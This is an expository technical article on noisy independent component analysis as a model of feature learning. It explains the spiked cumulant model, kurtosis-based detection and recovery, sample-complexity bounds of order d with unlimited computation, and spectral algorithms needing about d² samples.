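# Statistical-to-computational gaps in unsupervised feature learning: the case of noisy independent component analysis

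## What is noisy independent component analysis, and why does it model feature learning?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for separating mixed measurements into independent underlying signals. In the usual example, several people speak in a room with several microphones. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices, and the goal is to recover the individual voices from the recordings alone. In *Nonparametric Evaluation of Noisy ICA Solutions*, Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) trace ICA to 1980s work on this problem, which engineers call blind source separation.

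Noisy ICA adds random Gaussian noise to the mixture. In its simplest version, the data are non-Gaussian along one hidden direction and pure Gaussian noise along all the others. Theorists use this version to isolate the general question of how many examples it takes to find a pattern that does not show up in averages or correlations. The number seems to depend on how much computation is allowed. With unlimited computation, a number of examples proportional to d, the number of input dimensions, is enough. Every known algorithm with a reasonable running time needs at least about d² examples.

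### Directions, variance and whitening

An input such as an image patch is a list of d numbers, or a point x in d-dimensional space. In this literature, a feature is a direction in that space, given by a unit vector w, together with the projection w·x, which measures how far x extends along w. For image patches, w is a small picture, usually called a filter, and w·x is large when the patch resembles it. Learning a feature means finding a useful w from data.

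The simplest way to rank directions is by variance. The covariance of two coordinates is the average of their product once each has mean zero. The d × d covariance matrix holds the covariances of all pairs of coordinates, and it determines the variance of w·x for every w. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. For example, if two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, PCA first returns (1, 1)/√2, which adds the pixels and has variance 1.8, and then (1, −1)/√2, which subtracts them and has variance 0.2.

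Whitening removes this information with a linear transformation that gives the inputs identity covariance, so every direction has variance 1. In the two-pixel example, it divides the sum by √1.8 (about 1.34) and the difference by √0.2 (about 0.45). PCA can then no longer rank directions by variance. ICA programs still routinely whiten first because, without noise, identity covariance restricts the unknown mixing to a rotation or reflection, which leaves much less to search.

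### Cumulants and excess kurtosis

Data with identity covariance can still have structure. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips with values ±1, and x₃ is their product. Every pair is uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix is the identity, yet x₁x₂x₃ always equals 1.

Cumulants measure dependence of this kind. The second-order cumulant is the covariance. The third-order one is the average of a triple product of centred variables, and it equals 1 in the coin example. From order four upwards the definition also subtracts whatever the lower orders already account for. For a single variable X, the cumulants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on are the coefficients in the expansion

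log E[exp(itX)] = κ₁(it) + κ₂(it)²/2! + κ₃(it)³/3! + …

*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) proves the three properties of cumulants that matter most for what follows. Each cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their cumulants of the same order. Multiplying a variable by *a* multiplies its m-th cumulant by *a*ᵐ. All cumulants of a Gaussian variable above the second order are zero, so any variable with a non-zero cumulant above the second order is not Gaussian.

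For a variable s with mean 0 and variance 1, the fourth cumulant is E[s⁴] − 3, also called excess kurtosis. A fair coin flip with values ±1 always has s⁴ = 1, so its excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value. A uniform distribution has −1.2, and the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, has +3. A Gaussian has 0, which makes excess kurtosis a convenient measure of non-Gaussianity, but some variables that are far from Gaussian also have 0. For example, a variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3 and ±√3 with probability 1/6 each has variance 1 and excess kurtosis 0.

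### Why the method looks for non-Gaussian projections

Mixing independent variables tends to make them more Gaussian, which is the central limit theorem at work. If s₁ and s₂ are independent coin flips, each has excess kurtosis −2, whereas (s₁ + s₂)/√2 has excess kurtosis −1. More generally, take independent sources s₁, s₂, … of variance 1 and a unit vector of weights w. The additivity and scaling rules for cumulants give

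κ₄(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) = w₁⁴κ₄(s₁) + w₂⁴κ₄(s₂) + …

The squares of the weights sum to 1, so their fourth powers sum to less than 1 unless only one weight is non-zero. As Forré shows, this means the projection with the largest absolute kurtosis is a single source, provided at least one source has non-zero kurtosis. Searching for the least Gaussian projection is therefore a way to unmix the data.

An ICA algorithm fixes a contrast function G, which scores a single projected value, and looks for the w at which the average of G(w·x) over the data is most extreme. Kurtosis corresponds to G(s) = s⁴ − 3. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) points out that PCA does the same with G(s) = s². On whitened data the average of s² is 1 for every w, which is another way to see why PCA fails there.

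No algorithm can separate Gaussian sources from one another. Two independent Gaussian variables of equal variance have a joint density that depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the pair by any angle leaves this distribution unchanged, so no amount of data can identify the original axes. A single Gaussian source is harmless, because its direction is determined once the others have been found. Identifiability requires those other sources to be non-Gaussian, which is a weaker condition than having non-zero kurtosis.

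Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) note in *Natural Image Coding in V1* that ICA of natural image patches yields small oriented edge filters, while PCA does not. Ricci and colleagues show that these filters resemble the ones in the first layer of convolutional networks, the standard neural networks for image recognition. Searching for non-Gaussian directions is therefore enough to produce features that deep networks also learn, so ICA is a model of feature learning that is simple enough to analyze exactly.

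### The spiked cumulant model, step by step

Most of this analysis uses a model with a single feature, a unit vector v called the spike. Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) call it the spiked cumulant model in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, while Ricci and colleagues mostly call the same model the noisy ICA model.

Start with z, a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. Then flip a fair coin to get ν = +1 or −1, the latent variable, afresh for each sample. Add the two together with a weight β, the signal strength:

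x̃ = √β ν v + z

At this stage the data form two round clouds, centred at √β v and −√β v. The variance is 1 + β along v and 1 in every direction orthogonal to v, so PCA can find the spike.

We can compare this halfway stage with the spiked covariance model, also called the spiked Wishart model, in which ν is a standard Gaussian number. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) describes that model as a decades-old theoretical testbed. All its inputs are Gaussian, and v differs from other directions only in its variance. The largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance separates from the noise eigenvalues once β exceeds √(d/n), where n is the number of samples. This means n must exceed d/β², which is d/100 for β = 10.

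The last step is to whiten. The covariance of x̃ is the identity plus β vvᵀ, so the whitening matrix S has to shrink the component along v by a factor √(1 + β) and leave the rest alone:

S = I − [β / (1 + β + √(1 + β))] vvᵀ

The model is then

x = S(√β ν v + z)

S is part of the process that generates the data. Searching for v doesn't require knowing S, and knowing it would reveal v. Ricci and colleagues offer another reading, in which the noise has less variance along v than in other directions, by just enough to cancel the variance that the latent variable adds. Raw data would rarely contain such an exact cancellation, but whitening produces it.

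The coin flip and the whitening are both necessary to make the problem hard. Without the coin flip, the data come from the spiked covariance model, and whitening them leaves only noise. Székely and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty of the spiked cumulant model to the whitening, because without it second-order statistics, such as the variance, would reveal the spike from a number of samples proportional to d.

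What remains along v after whitening is easy to write down. Call the projection s = v·x. Then

s = √(1/(1 + β)) (v·z) + √(β/(1 + β)) ν

The two squared weights sum to 1, and both v·z and ν have variance 1, so s has variance 1, the same as every other direction. For the fourth cumulant, the Gaussian part contributes nothing. The coin flip has excess kurtosis −2, and its weight enters to the fourth power, which gives

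κ₄(s) = −2β²/(1 + β)²

This is −0.5 at β = 1 and −1.65 at β = 10, and it approaches −2 as β grows. Because the coin is fair, all odd cumulants are also zero, and the fourth is the first that depends on v.

For β = 10, the values of s cluster around +0.95 and −0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.30 within each cluster. In d dimensions, the data therefore lie in two thin parallel slabs perpendicular to v, which is why the wider class of models that includes this one is nicknamed "Gaussian pancakes". The slabs are obvious when viewed edge-on but look like a Gaussian cloud from almost any other angle.

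The blurring follows an exact rule. Let α = w·v be the overlap between a candidate direction w and the spike, that is, the cosine of the angle between them. The projection on w is then

w·x = α s + √(1 − α²) g

where g is standard Gaussian and independent of s. By the scaling rule its excess kurtosis is α⁴κ₄(s), the value on the spike times α⁴.

A random direction in d dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√d with any fixed v, so α⁴ is about 1/d². With d = 100 and β = 10, the excess kurtosis is −1.65 along v but only about −0.000165 along a random direction. Someone who already knew v could confirm it with a hundred samples, since the estimated excess kurtosis of pure Gaussian noise would then differ from zero by only about 0.5. Finding v is much harder because the kurtosis along a typical starting direction gives almost no information about where v lies. Averaging products of coordinates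 instead of using projections does not help. The average of x₁x₂x₃x₄ is κ₄(s)v₁v₂v₃v₄, which is also smaller than κ₄(s) by a factor of d² when the entries of v are all of size 1/√d.

### How it differs from classical ICA

Much of the theory concerns classical ICA, in which the inputs are X = AS. Here S is a vector of d independent sources (not the whitening matrix) and A is an unknown d × d mixing matrix. There is no separate noise term, and at most one source may be Gaussian. The data then determine A up to the scale, sign and order of its columns. Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, use this model and assume that the excess kurtosis of each source is bounded away from zero, though they remark that one source can be an exception.

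| Model | Inputs | Directions to find | What sets them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiked covariance (Wishart) | √β ν v + z, with ν Gaussian | one | variance 1 + β |
| Spiked cumulant (one-source noisy ICA) | S(√β ν v + z), with ν = ±1 | one | kurtosis, at variance 1 |
| Classical ICA | X = AS, without noise | d | a non-Gaussian source along each |

One can write the spiked cumulant model in the classical form by combining the noise along v and the coin flip into a single source s. The other d − 1 sources are Gaussian. But the classical conditions exclude this case. Only v is identifiable, and the remaining directions are interchangeable.

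The two models also differ in the excess kurtosis of a random starting projection. It is about −6/d in the classical model with d coin-flip sources, because all of them contribute, and of order 1/d² in the one-source model. With d = 100, these values are roughly −0.06 and −0.000165.

A theorem about one model therefore does not apply to the other without further argument, and papers do not always distinguish the two. For instance, Ricci and colleagues take the limits for recovering the spike in the noisy model partly from Auddy and Yuan, who proved theirs for X = AS. The powers of d may well be the same in both models, but it should be clear which model each result is about.

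A more general noisy model, x = Bz + g, has several sources z and Gaussian noise g of unknown covariance. Kumar and colleagues explain that even whitening becomes a problem in this model, because the covariance of the data combines the contributions of the sources and the noise. Whitening with this covariance no longer turns B into a rotation. This complication disappears with a single source, since there are no other source directions for v to be orthogonal to.

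### Samples, running time and the gap

The sample complexity of a method is the number of samples n that it needs. When the dimension d is large, n depends mostly on the power of d, so theorists write n = d^θ and look for the smallest exponent θ at which the method works, ignoring constant factors and usually logarithms. A grey-scale patch of 64 × 64 pixels has d = 4,096, so a method needs about four thousand patches if θ = 1, about 17 million if θ = 2, and nearly 300 trillion if θ = 4.

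An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of d. Computer scientists treat this as the rough boundary of what is feasible. Trying every candidate direction is far beyond that boundary. If each entry of v is either +1/√d or −1/√d, there are 2^d candidates, or about 10³⁰ when d = 100.

Success also needs a definition, and there are two standard choices. One is detection, which means deciding whether n samples come from the spiked model or from pure Gaussian noise. Székely and colleagues use a strict version, in which the probabilities of both kinds of error must go to zero as the problem grows.

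Recovery means producing a vector w that points along the spike. Since ν is symmetric, v and −v give the same data distribution, so only the size of the overlap α matters. Weak recovery requires an overlap that does not shrink to zero as d grows. A random guess fails because its overlap is about 1/√d. Strong recovery requires an overlap that tends to 1. Neither requires recovering the latent variable ν. At β = 1, even someone who knew v exactly would get the sign of ν wrong in about 16% of the samples.

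Recovery is normally at least as hard as detection, because anyone who has found a good w can test for a spike by computing the kurtosis of w·x on fresh samples. But Li (2026), in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, describes detection–recovery gaps in many high-dimensional problems, where efficient algorithms can detect a signal that they cannot yet locate. Li also notes that the standard way of arguing that detection is hard does not extend naturally to estimation. This matters for ICA because Székely and colleagues derive limits on detection in the spiked cumulant model, while Auddy and Yuan derive limits on recovery in the classical model.

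In the spiked cumulant model, no method can detect the spike when θ is below 1. When θ is between 1 and 2, exhaustive search can find it, but no known polynomial-time algorithm can. Above 2, efficient algorithms succeed. The range from d to d² samples is therefore called a statistical-to-computational gap. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) lists similar gaps in many problems, including community detection in networks, sparse PCA and the decomposition of tensors (arrays with more than two indices). The lower edge of the gap is proven. The upper edge rests on a conjecture about what efficient algorithms can do, which would be refuted by an efficient algorithm that worked below d² samples. The first open question is therefore whether the gap is real. The next are how close practical learning methods come to d², and whether real data have some property that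 makes such features easier to learn.

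## How many samples are enough if computation is unlimited?

With unlimited computation, the number of samples needed, n, is of order d, which is the lower edge of the gap. A calculation of how closely the spiked data resemble pure noise shows that fewer samples are not enough. Searching every direction works with order d samples if the directions are scored well. The obvious score, the sample kurtosis, can require about d² samples even with unlimited running time.

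### Detection as a hypothesis test

Detecting the spike means choosing between two hypotheses. Under the null hypothesis Q, every sample is standard Gaussian noise. Under the alternative P, all n samples come from the spiked cumulant model with the same randomly drawn spike v. Székely and colleagues let each entry of v be +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability.

The likelihood ratio L is the density of the whole data set under P divided by its density under Q. Its average under Q is always 1. Its mean square, ‖L‖² = E_Q[L²], is large when some data sets are far more likely under P than under Q. Now take any test, and let A be the collection of data sets for which it reports a spike. The probability of a false alarm is Q(A), and the probability of a correct detection is P(A). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

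P(A) ≤ ‖L‖ √Q(A)

If ‖L‖ stays bounded as d grows, any test whose false-alarm rate goes to zero also has a detection rate that goes to zero, so reliable detection is impossible. Statisticians call this argument the second moment method.

A diverging norm of the likelihood ratio does not guarantee that detection is possible, and Székely and colleagues repeat a simple counterexample. In it, some test can tell P and Q apart perfectly in the limit, and a single fair coin flip decides whether a whole data set from P′ is drawn from P or from Q. If L is the likelihood ratio of P to Q, then the ratio of P′ to Q is (1 + L)/2, so its norm also diverges. But half of the data sets from P′ are pure noise drawn from Q, so no test can distinguish them from other noise. Such examples are artificial, and a diverging norm is usually a good sign that detection is possible, but proving it requires a test that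 succeeds.

### The formula for the norm

L is an average over all possible spikes, so its square involves two independent draws of the spike, v and v′. Write ℓ(x|v) for the likelihood ratio of a single sample when v is known. The quantity that matters is

f = E[ℓ(x|v) ℓ(x|v′)], with x pure noise

By symmetry, f depends on the two spikes only through their overlap λ = v·v′. If the two vectors agree in j of their d entries, then λ = 2j/d − 1. The n samples are independent once the spikes are fixed, so each contributes one factor of f. The theorem of Székely and colleagues is therefore a sum over j, weighted by the probability of j agreements:

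‖L‖² = Σⱼ (d choose j) 2⁻ᵈ f(β, 2j/d − 1)ⁿ, with j running from 0 to d

In general, f is an average over two independent latent variables. For the coin flip there are only four cases, and with r = βλ/(1 + β) they combine into

f = [exp(r/(1 + r)) + exp(−r/(1 − r))] / (2√(1 − r²))

f is 1 when the two spikes are orthogonal. When their overlap is small, f is about 1 + κ4(s)²λ⁴/24, where κ4(s) is the excess kurtosis along the spike. When the spikes are identical and β = 10, f is 1.93.

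When d = 100 and β = 10, two random spikes typically have an overlap of about 0.1. At that overlap f exceeds 1 by only 0.00001, so a thousand samples raise fⁿ to 1.01. Two random spikes are identical with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but identical spikes contribute 1.93ⁿ, which exceeds 2¹⁰⁰ at about 105 samples. The norm therefore diverges because of extremely rare pairs. Typical pairs start to matter only when n is of order d², which is why restricting the tests to low-degree polynomials gives a different threshold.

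To show that the norm stays bounded below d, Székely and colleagues prove that f is at most 1 + Cλ², where C depends on β. This is at most exp(Cλ²), so ‖L‖² is at most the average of exp(Cnλ²). The overlap λ has mean 0 and variance 1/d, and its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian. A standard calculation then gives

‖L‖² ≤ 1/√(1 − 2Cn/d) whenever 2Cn < d

If n grows more slowly than d, the right-hand side tends to 1, which is stronger than staying bounded. P and Q then become indistinguishable, so no test does better than guessing.

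One term of the sum is enough to show that the norm diverges when n/d exceeds ln 2/ln f(β, 1) by any fixed margin. This term comes from identical spikes and equals f(β, 1)ⁿ/2ᵈ, which then grows without limit. Székely and colleagues do not prove that the norm stays bounded when n/d is below this threshold, but their numerical results suggest that it does. At n = d, they find that the norm is bounded for β below about 10.7 and diverges for larger β.

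The formula requires the latent variable ν to have tails light enough that E[exp(ν²/2)] is finite. The Laplace distribution violates this condition, so the norm is infinite for every n and the second moment method gives no information about the difficulty of the problem.

### Trying every direction

We can prove that detection is possible by searching a finite grid of directions. Every unit vector lies within distance 1/4 of some direction in a suitable grid of at most 9ᵈ directions. The grid direction w nearest to the spike has an overlap of at least 0.969 with it, so by the α⁴ rule, w keeps at least 88% of the spike's excess kurtosis.

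Now score each grid direction by averaging a bounded function of w·x over the samples, for instance the fourth power of w·x with all large values cut off at a fixed level. If the function takes values between 0 and B, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average is wrong by more than t to 2exp(−2nt²/B²). Adding up this probability over the whole grid gives at most

2 · 9ᵈ · exp(−2nt²/B²)

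This sum goes to zero once n exceeds about 1.1(B/t)²d by a constant factor, because the error probability for each direction then shrinks fast enough in n to offset the exponential growth in d of the number of directions. All the scores are then accurate at once. If t is small enough, the grid contains a direction with a clearly non-Gaussian score only when there is a spike, and any such direction has an overlap with v that does not shrink. Order d samples therefore suffice for both detection and weak recovery.

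When the spike is a sign vector, the likelihood is a better score and gives explicit constants. Let Λ(w) be the sum of log ℓ(x|w) over the samples. Under pure noise, exp(Λ(w)) has average 1, so Λ(w) exceeds t with probability at most exp(−t). There are 2ᵈ candidates, so setting t slightly above d ln 2 makes false alarms rare. Under the spiked model, Λ(v) is close to nD, where D is the average of log ℓ(x|v) for a single sample. The search therefore succeeds when n is larger than d ln 2/D by any fixed factor above 1.

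For the coin flip, D is about 0.0098 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10. Together with the bounds on the norm, this gives the following sample sizes for large d:

| Signal strength | Norm provably bounded | Norm diverges | Likelihood search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | n below 28d | n above 39d | n above 71d |
| β = 10 | n below 0.76d | n above 1.05d | n above 1.4d |

The exponent is 1 in both rows, but the constant depends strongly on β. At β = 1 the two clusters merge into a single hump that is hard to tell from a Gaussian even along the right direction.

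Székely and colleagues ran the likelihood search on simulated data with coin-flip latent variables. They scored every sign vector and returned the most likely one. The fraction of runs that returned the correct spike rose steeply near θ = 1, where the number of samples is n = d^θ. Each added dimension doubles the number of candidates, so they could run the search only at small d, where an exponent is hard to distinguish from a constant factor. At d = 20 and β = 1, for example, 71d is 1,420 samples, or about d^2.4. The experiment is consistent with a threshold at θ = 1, but the evidence for the exponent comes from the proofs.

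### Why maximising the sample kurtosis fails

Without the cut-off, each direction w is scored by its ordinary sample kurtosis, the average of (w·x)⁴ minus 3. Auddy and Yuan prove that this method fails in classical ICA when n is much smaller than d², even with a perfect search over directions.

Their proof uses the direction of one data point, w = x₁/|x₁|. The squared length of x₁ is about d, so w·x₁ is about √d and its fourth power is about d². After division by n, this sample adds about d²/n to the average. The other samples are independent of w and contribute as usual. With d = 100 and n = 2,000, the sample excess kurtosis along x₁ is therefore about 5 too high. A Laplace source has an excess kurtosis of 3, so maximising sample kurtosis favours the spurious direction.

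Auddy and Yuan show that if n is below a certain constant times d², the sample kurtosis differs from the true kurtosis by at least 4 in some direction, with probability at least 1 − d⁻⁴. When n is much smaller than d², the direction that maximises the sample kurtosis becomes orthogonal to all d true source directions as d grows. This is possible even though the source directions form a basis, because a vector can have an overlap of only about 1/√d with each of them. A better optimiser would not help, since even the global maximum does not recover a source.

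The grid argument breaks down here because fourth powers are unbounded. For a Gaussian projection, the probability that a given sample adds t to the average is roughly exp(−√(nt)/2), which falls exponentially in √n rather than n. The number of directions is exponential in d, so √n has to be of order d to offset it, which again gives n of order d².

The distribution of the projected values, by contrast, hardly changes when one value out of n is extreme. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) recounts that every low-dimensional projection of pure Gaussian noise looks Gaussian as n/d tends to infinity. (Projection pursuit is the search for projections that look non-Gaussian.) When n is proportional to d, some projections of the noise look non-Gaussian, but their distance from a Gaussian remains bounded. The data therefore contain enough information well below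 d² samples, and the difficulty arises because the fourth moment is sensitive to single values.

### The obstruction disappears when the kurtosis is negative

In the spiked cumulant model with a coin flip, the spike has negative excess kurtosis (−1.65 at β = 10), so the estimator should pick the direction with the lowest sample kurtosis. The construction of Auddy and Yuan does not interfere with this search, because a large value of w·x can only raise the average fourth power.

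A short argument shows that the ordinary sample kurtosis then works with order d samples:

1. Cutting off large values can only lower an average of fourth powers, so the truncated average is a lower bound on the ordinary one.
2. By the grid argument, order d samples make the truncated average accurate in all directions at once. If the cut-off is high, its expected value is close to the true fourth moment, 3 + α⁴κ4(s). The ordinary sample kurtosis therefore cannot fall far below its true value in any direction.
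3. Along v itself the sample kurtosis is accurate, because v is one fixed direction that does not depend on the samples.
4. The minimiser scores at least as low as v. Its true kurtosis must then be almost as low as that of v, so α⁴ is close to 1.

This works only if the sign of the kurtosis is known. Many ICA methods maximise the absolute value of the kurtosis to find sources of either sign. At β = 10, such a method would select the direction of a data point whenever n is below about 0.6d².

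In *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, Grozavescu and Girolami (2026) prove a related theorem for two equally large Gaussian clusters, in a setting where the variance also carries information about the direction. They cut off the projections at a level of order √(log n) and minimise the resulting kurtosis. The minimiser recovers the direction from order d/κ4² samples, up to logarithms and model-dependent factors. Without the cut-off, their error bound has an additional term of order d²/n. This term may not mean that d² samples are needed, because the bound covers both upward and downward errors, and only downward errors can mislead a minimiser.

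Minimising the kurtosis fails when n is at most about d. Grozavescu and Girolami prove that if n is even and there are at least n − 1 dimensions of pure noise, some direction w orthogonal to the spike has a sample excess kurtosis of exactly −2. With that many dimensions, one can choose w so that half of the projected samples take one value and the other half take another. No distribution has an excess kurtosis below −2, so the true spike cannot have a lower value than w.

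### Robust estimates and the best possible error

For sources with positive kurtosis, order d samples suffice only with a better estimate of the fourth moment than the ordinary average. Auddy and Yuan use Olivier Catoni's method. The ordinary average of (w·x)⁴ is the number m for which the deviations (w·x)⁴ − m sum to zero. Catoni's method applies a function that grows only logarithmically to each deviation, then finds the m for which the results sum to zero. A sample with (w·x)⁴ = d² therefore has little more influence than one for which (w·x)⁴ is moderately large.

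This estimate needs only a finite variance of (w·x)⁴, yet its error probabilities are like those of a Gaussian average. For a single direction, its error is of order √(d/n) except with probability about exp(−3d). The grid has at most 9ᵈ, or about exp(2.2d), directions, so all the estimates are this accurate together except with probability of order exp(−0.8d). Auddy and Yuan then reconstruct the whole fourth-order cumulant tensor. They consider only tensors that d independent sources in orthogonal directions could produce, choose the one that best matches the grid estimates, and read off the directions. Their construction relies on this restriction, so it does not provide a way to estimate general cumulant tensors.

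The resulting directions have an error of order √(d/n), measured by the sine of the angle between an estimated direction and the true one. Reaching an error of ε takes about d/ε² samples, so halving the error takes four times as many. Auddy and Yuan also prove that this rate is minimax optimal, meaning no estimator can improve the worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

The proof of optimality counts the possibilities the data must distinguish. Each source is a weighted sum of a Gaussian and a coin flip, like the projection s in the spiked cumulant model. There is a set of mixing matrices, with size exponential in d², in which the columns of any two matrices differ by an average squared distance of about δ. The n samples provide at most about ndδ units of information for telling two of these matrices apart. Identifying one matrix in the set takes about d² units, so δ cannot be much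 smaller than d/n.

The same counting argument gives the same lower bound on the optimal rate in the one-source (single-spike) model, although Auddy and Yuan state their theorem only for classical ICA. The number of candidate directions is exponential in d, and n samples provide about nδ units of information, so the error is at least of order √(d/n).

The estimator is far too slow to run. At d = 100, the grid can contain up to 10⁹⁵ directions, and fitting the tensor to the grid estimates requires solving a non-convex optimisation problem.

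## How many samples do efficient algorithms need?

Order d² samples are enough for an efficient algorithm that builds one d × d matrix from the data and computes an eigenvector. When the number of samples n grows more slowly than d², no low-degree polynomial in the data can detect the spike. Low-degree polynomials cover this algorithm and many other efficient ones, so theorists place the upper edge of the gap at d².

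### A matrix that has the spike as an eigenvector

Kurtosis is a weak signal for finding the spike because a direction with overlap α has only α⁴ times the kurtosis of v. The covariance between |x|² and (w·x)², which also uses the length of each sample, gives a stronger signal. In pure noise, longer samples tend to extend further in every direction, and this covariance is exactly 2 for every unit vector w. Along the spike, it is the variance of s², which is 2 + κ4(s). For β = 10 this is only 0.35, because s stays close to ±0.95 whether the sample is long or short. For a direction with overlap α, the covariance is 2 + α²κ4(s). At a random starting direction, it therefore differs from 2 by order 1/d, while the kurtosis is only of order 1/d².

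The squared length has mean d, so the following matrix estimates these covariances for all directions at once:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ (|xᵢ|² − d) xᵢxᵢᵀ

Its expectation is

E[M] = 2I + κ4(s) vvᵀ

We can check this in coordinates where v is the first axis, so that x = (s, g₂, …, g_d), where the gⱼ are independent standard Gaussians. The first diagonal entry is E[s⁴] + (d − 1) − d = 2 + κ4(s). Every other diagonal entry is 1 + 3 + (d − 2) − d = 2. The off-diagonal entries are zero because each is an average of terms containing an odd power of some gⱼ.

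The spike is therefore an eigenvector of E[M] with eigenvalue 2 + κ4(s), and every direction orthogonal to it has eigenvalue 2. The algorithm computes M and returns the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue if the kurtosis is negative, or the largest if it is positive. For d = 100 and κ4(s) = −1.65, E[M] has one eigenvalue equal to 0.35 and ninety-nine equal to 2. Standard linear algebra routines find the extreme eigenvector without a good starting guess. Multiplying a vector by M takes one pass through the data, or about nd operations.

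### How large the sampling error is

The weight |x|² − d has a standard deviation of about √(2d). The product of two different coordinates of x has variance 1, so each off-diagonal entry of M fluctuates by about √(2d/n). A large symmetric matrix of independent noise entries with standard deviation σ has eigenvalues between −2σ√d and 2σ√d. The entries of M are only uncorrelated, but the same formula gives the right edge when n is much larger than d. The sampling error is then

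‖M − E[M]‖ ≈ 2√d · √(2d/n) = 2√2 d/√n

The eigenvector is accurate when this error is small compared with |κ4(s)|, the distance between the special eigenvalue and the others. That requires n to be well above d²/κ4(s)².

Random matrix theory also predicts that the eigenvector starts to carry information about v at n = 2d²/κ4(s)². Above this sample size, |κ4(s)| exceeds half of the sampling error and the special eigenvalue separates from the noise. The squared overlap between the eigenvector and v is then about 1 − 2d²/(nκ4(s)²).

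For d = 100 and κ4(s) = −1.65, the separation happens at about 7,300 samples, or about 8,200 if we include the smaller terms that matter at this dimension. With 1,000 samples, the sampling error is about 9, much larger than the signal of 1.65. The overlap is about 0.85 with 30,000 samples and about 0.96 with 100,000. A weaker signal requires many more samples. At β = 1, the excess kurtosis is −0.5, and the separation requires more than 80,000 samples.

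### Where the method comes from

Jean-François Cardoso proposed a close relative of this algorithm, called fourth-order blind identification, in 1989. It whitens the data and computes the eigenvectors of the average of |x|²xxᵀ. Leaving out the −d changes the expected matrix only by a multiple of the identity, so its eigenvectors stay the same.

However, the sampling error can change a great deal. Since |x|² is close to d, the average of |x|²xxᵀ contains d times the sample covariance matrix, which has an error of about 2√(d/n). This term therefore contributes an error of about 2d^(3/2)/√n, and making it small takes more than d³ samples. At d = 100 and n = 30,000 it is about 11.5, compared with 1.6 for M. Subtracting d inside the average removes this error. Whitening the samples with their own covariance also removes it, because the average of xxᵀ then equals the identity exactly.

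Computer scientists reached the same matrix from a different problem. If the samples are the rows of an n × d matrix, its columns span a d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space that contains the vector (s₁, …, sₙ) of projections on the spike. Finding v then means finding one unusual vector hidden in an otherwise random subspace. In *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs*, Hopkins, Schramm and colleagues (2015) studied the case in which the hidden vector is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. The best earlier guarantees came from sum-of-squares methods, which solve large convex optimisation problems. The paper's algorithm runs in time nearly linear in the size of the input and works for subspaces of dimension up to about √n, that is, when n is at least about d².

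Mao and Wein (2021), in *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace*, sharpened the analysis and extended it to dense vectors, such as those with random ±1 entries. They subtract a multiple of the identity so that only κ4(s)vvᵀ remains in expectation, then take the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value, so they don't need to know the sign of the kurtosis. When s is bounded and its kurtosis is bounded away from zero, they prove an error bound of order d/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The bound applies to each projection w·xᵢ separately, so the method also estimates every individual sᵢ. They prove the same guarantee for samples whitened with their own covariance, since the true covariance is usually unknown in practice.

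Mao and Wein also show how the number of samples needed depends on sparsity. Suppose s is zero except with probability ρ, and is Gaussian with variance 1/ρ otherwise. Its excess kurtosis is 3/ρ − 3, which is large when ρ is small. The method succeeds once n is well above both d and (ρd)², up to logarithms, consistent with the d²/κ4(s)² above. When ρ is below about 1/√d, order d samples are enough up to logarithms, and the gap in the exponent closes, because the rare nonzero values of s are so large that they can be identified from the length of a sample alone.

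### Several sources with equal kurtosis

In the classical model, where d independent sources lie along orthogonal directions a₁, …, a_d, the expectation of M becomes

E[M] = 2I + κ4(S₁)a₁a₁ᵀ + … + κ4(S_d)a_d a_dᵀ

If all sources have the same kurtosis, the sum is a multiple of the identity and M contains no information about the directions. If only two sources have the same kurtosis, M determines the plane they span but not the two directions within it. Signals of the same kind often have similar kurtosis, so this is a serious limitation. The spiked cumulant model avoids this problem because it has only one non-Gaussian source.

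Auddy and Yuan handle equal sources with a technique called random slicing. They start from the fourth-order cumulant tensor, the d × d × d × d array C of joint cumulants of four coordinates. Multiplying its last two indices by a d × d matrix G and summing over them gives an ordinary matrix:

Σₖₗ Cᵢⱼₖₗ Gₖₗ = the (i, j) entry of Σₘ κ4(Sₘ)(aₘᵀGaₘ) aₘaₘᵀ

Choosing G = I makes every factor aₘᵀGaₘ equal to 1, which gives Cardoso's method and its problem with ties. Auddy and Yuan instead fill G with independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each source then has its own random factor, so sources with equal kurtosis get different eigenvalues.

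A single random slice may not have a largest eigenvalue well separated from the second largest, so the algorithm draws at least order d² slices and keeps the one with the largest singular value. Over d² draws, the largest random factor for the source with the largest absolute kurtosis is about 2√(log d) in absolute value. In that same draw, the factors for the other d − 1 sources are still ordinary Gaussian numbers, and the largest of them is only about √(2 log d). With equal sources and d = 100, these values are roughly 4.3 and 3.0, which leaves a clear gap.

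The algorithm also needs an accurate enough estimate of the cumulant tensor. Estimating it with plain averages of fourth-order products takes order d³ samples, for much the same reason as the average of |x|²xxᵀ does. Auddy and Yuan instead treat the d² products of pairs of coordinates as a new vector, estimate its covariance, and add the known part that comes from its mean. They also split the data in half, use one half to find a d-dimensional subspace, and project the estimate from the other half onto it. With these corrections, a constant times d² samples is enough to find a starting direction whose angle to one of the true directions has a sine of at most 1/4, with a failure probability of order d⁻³.

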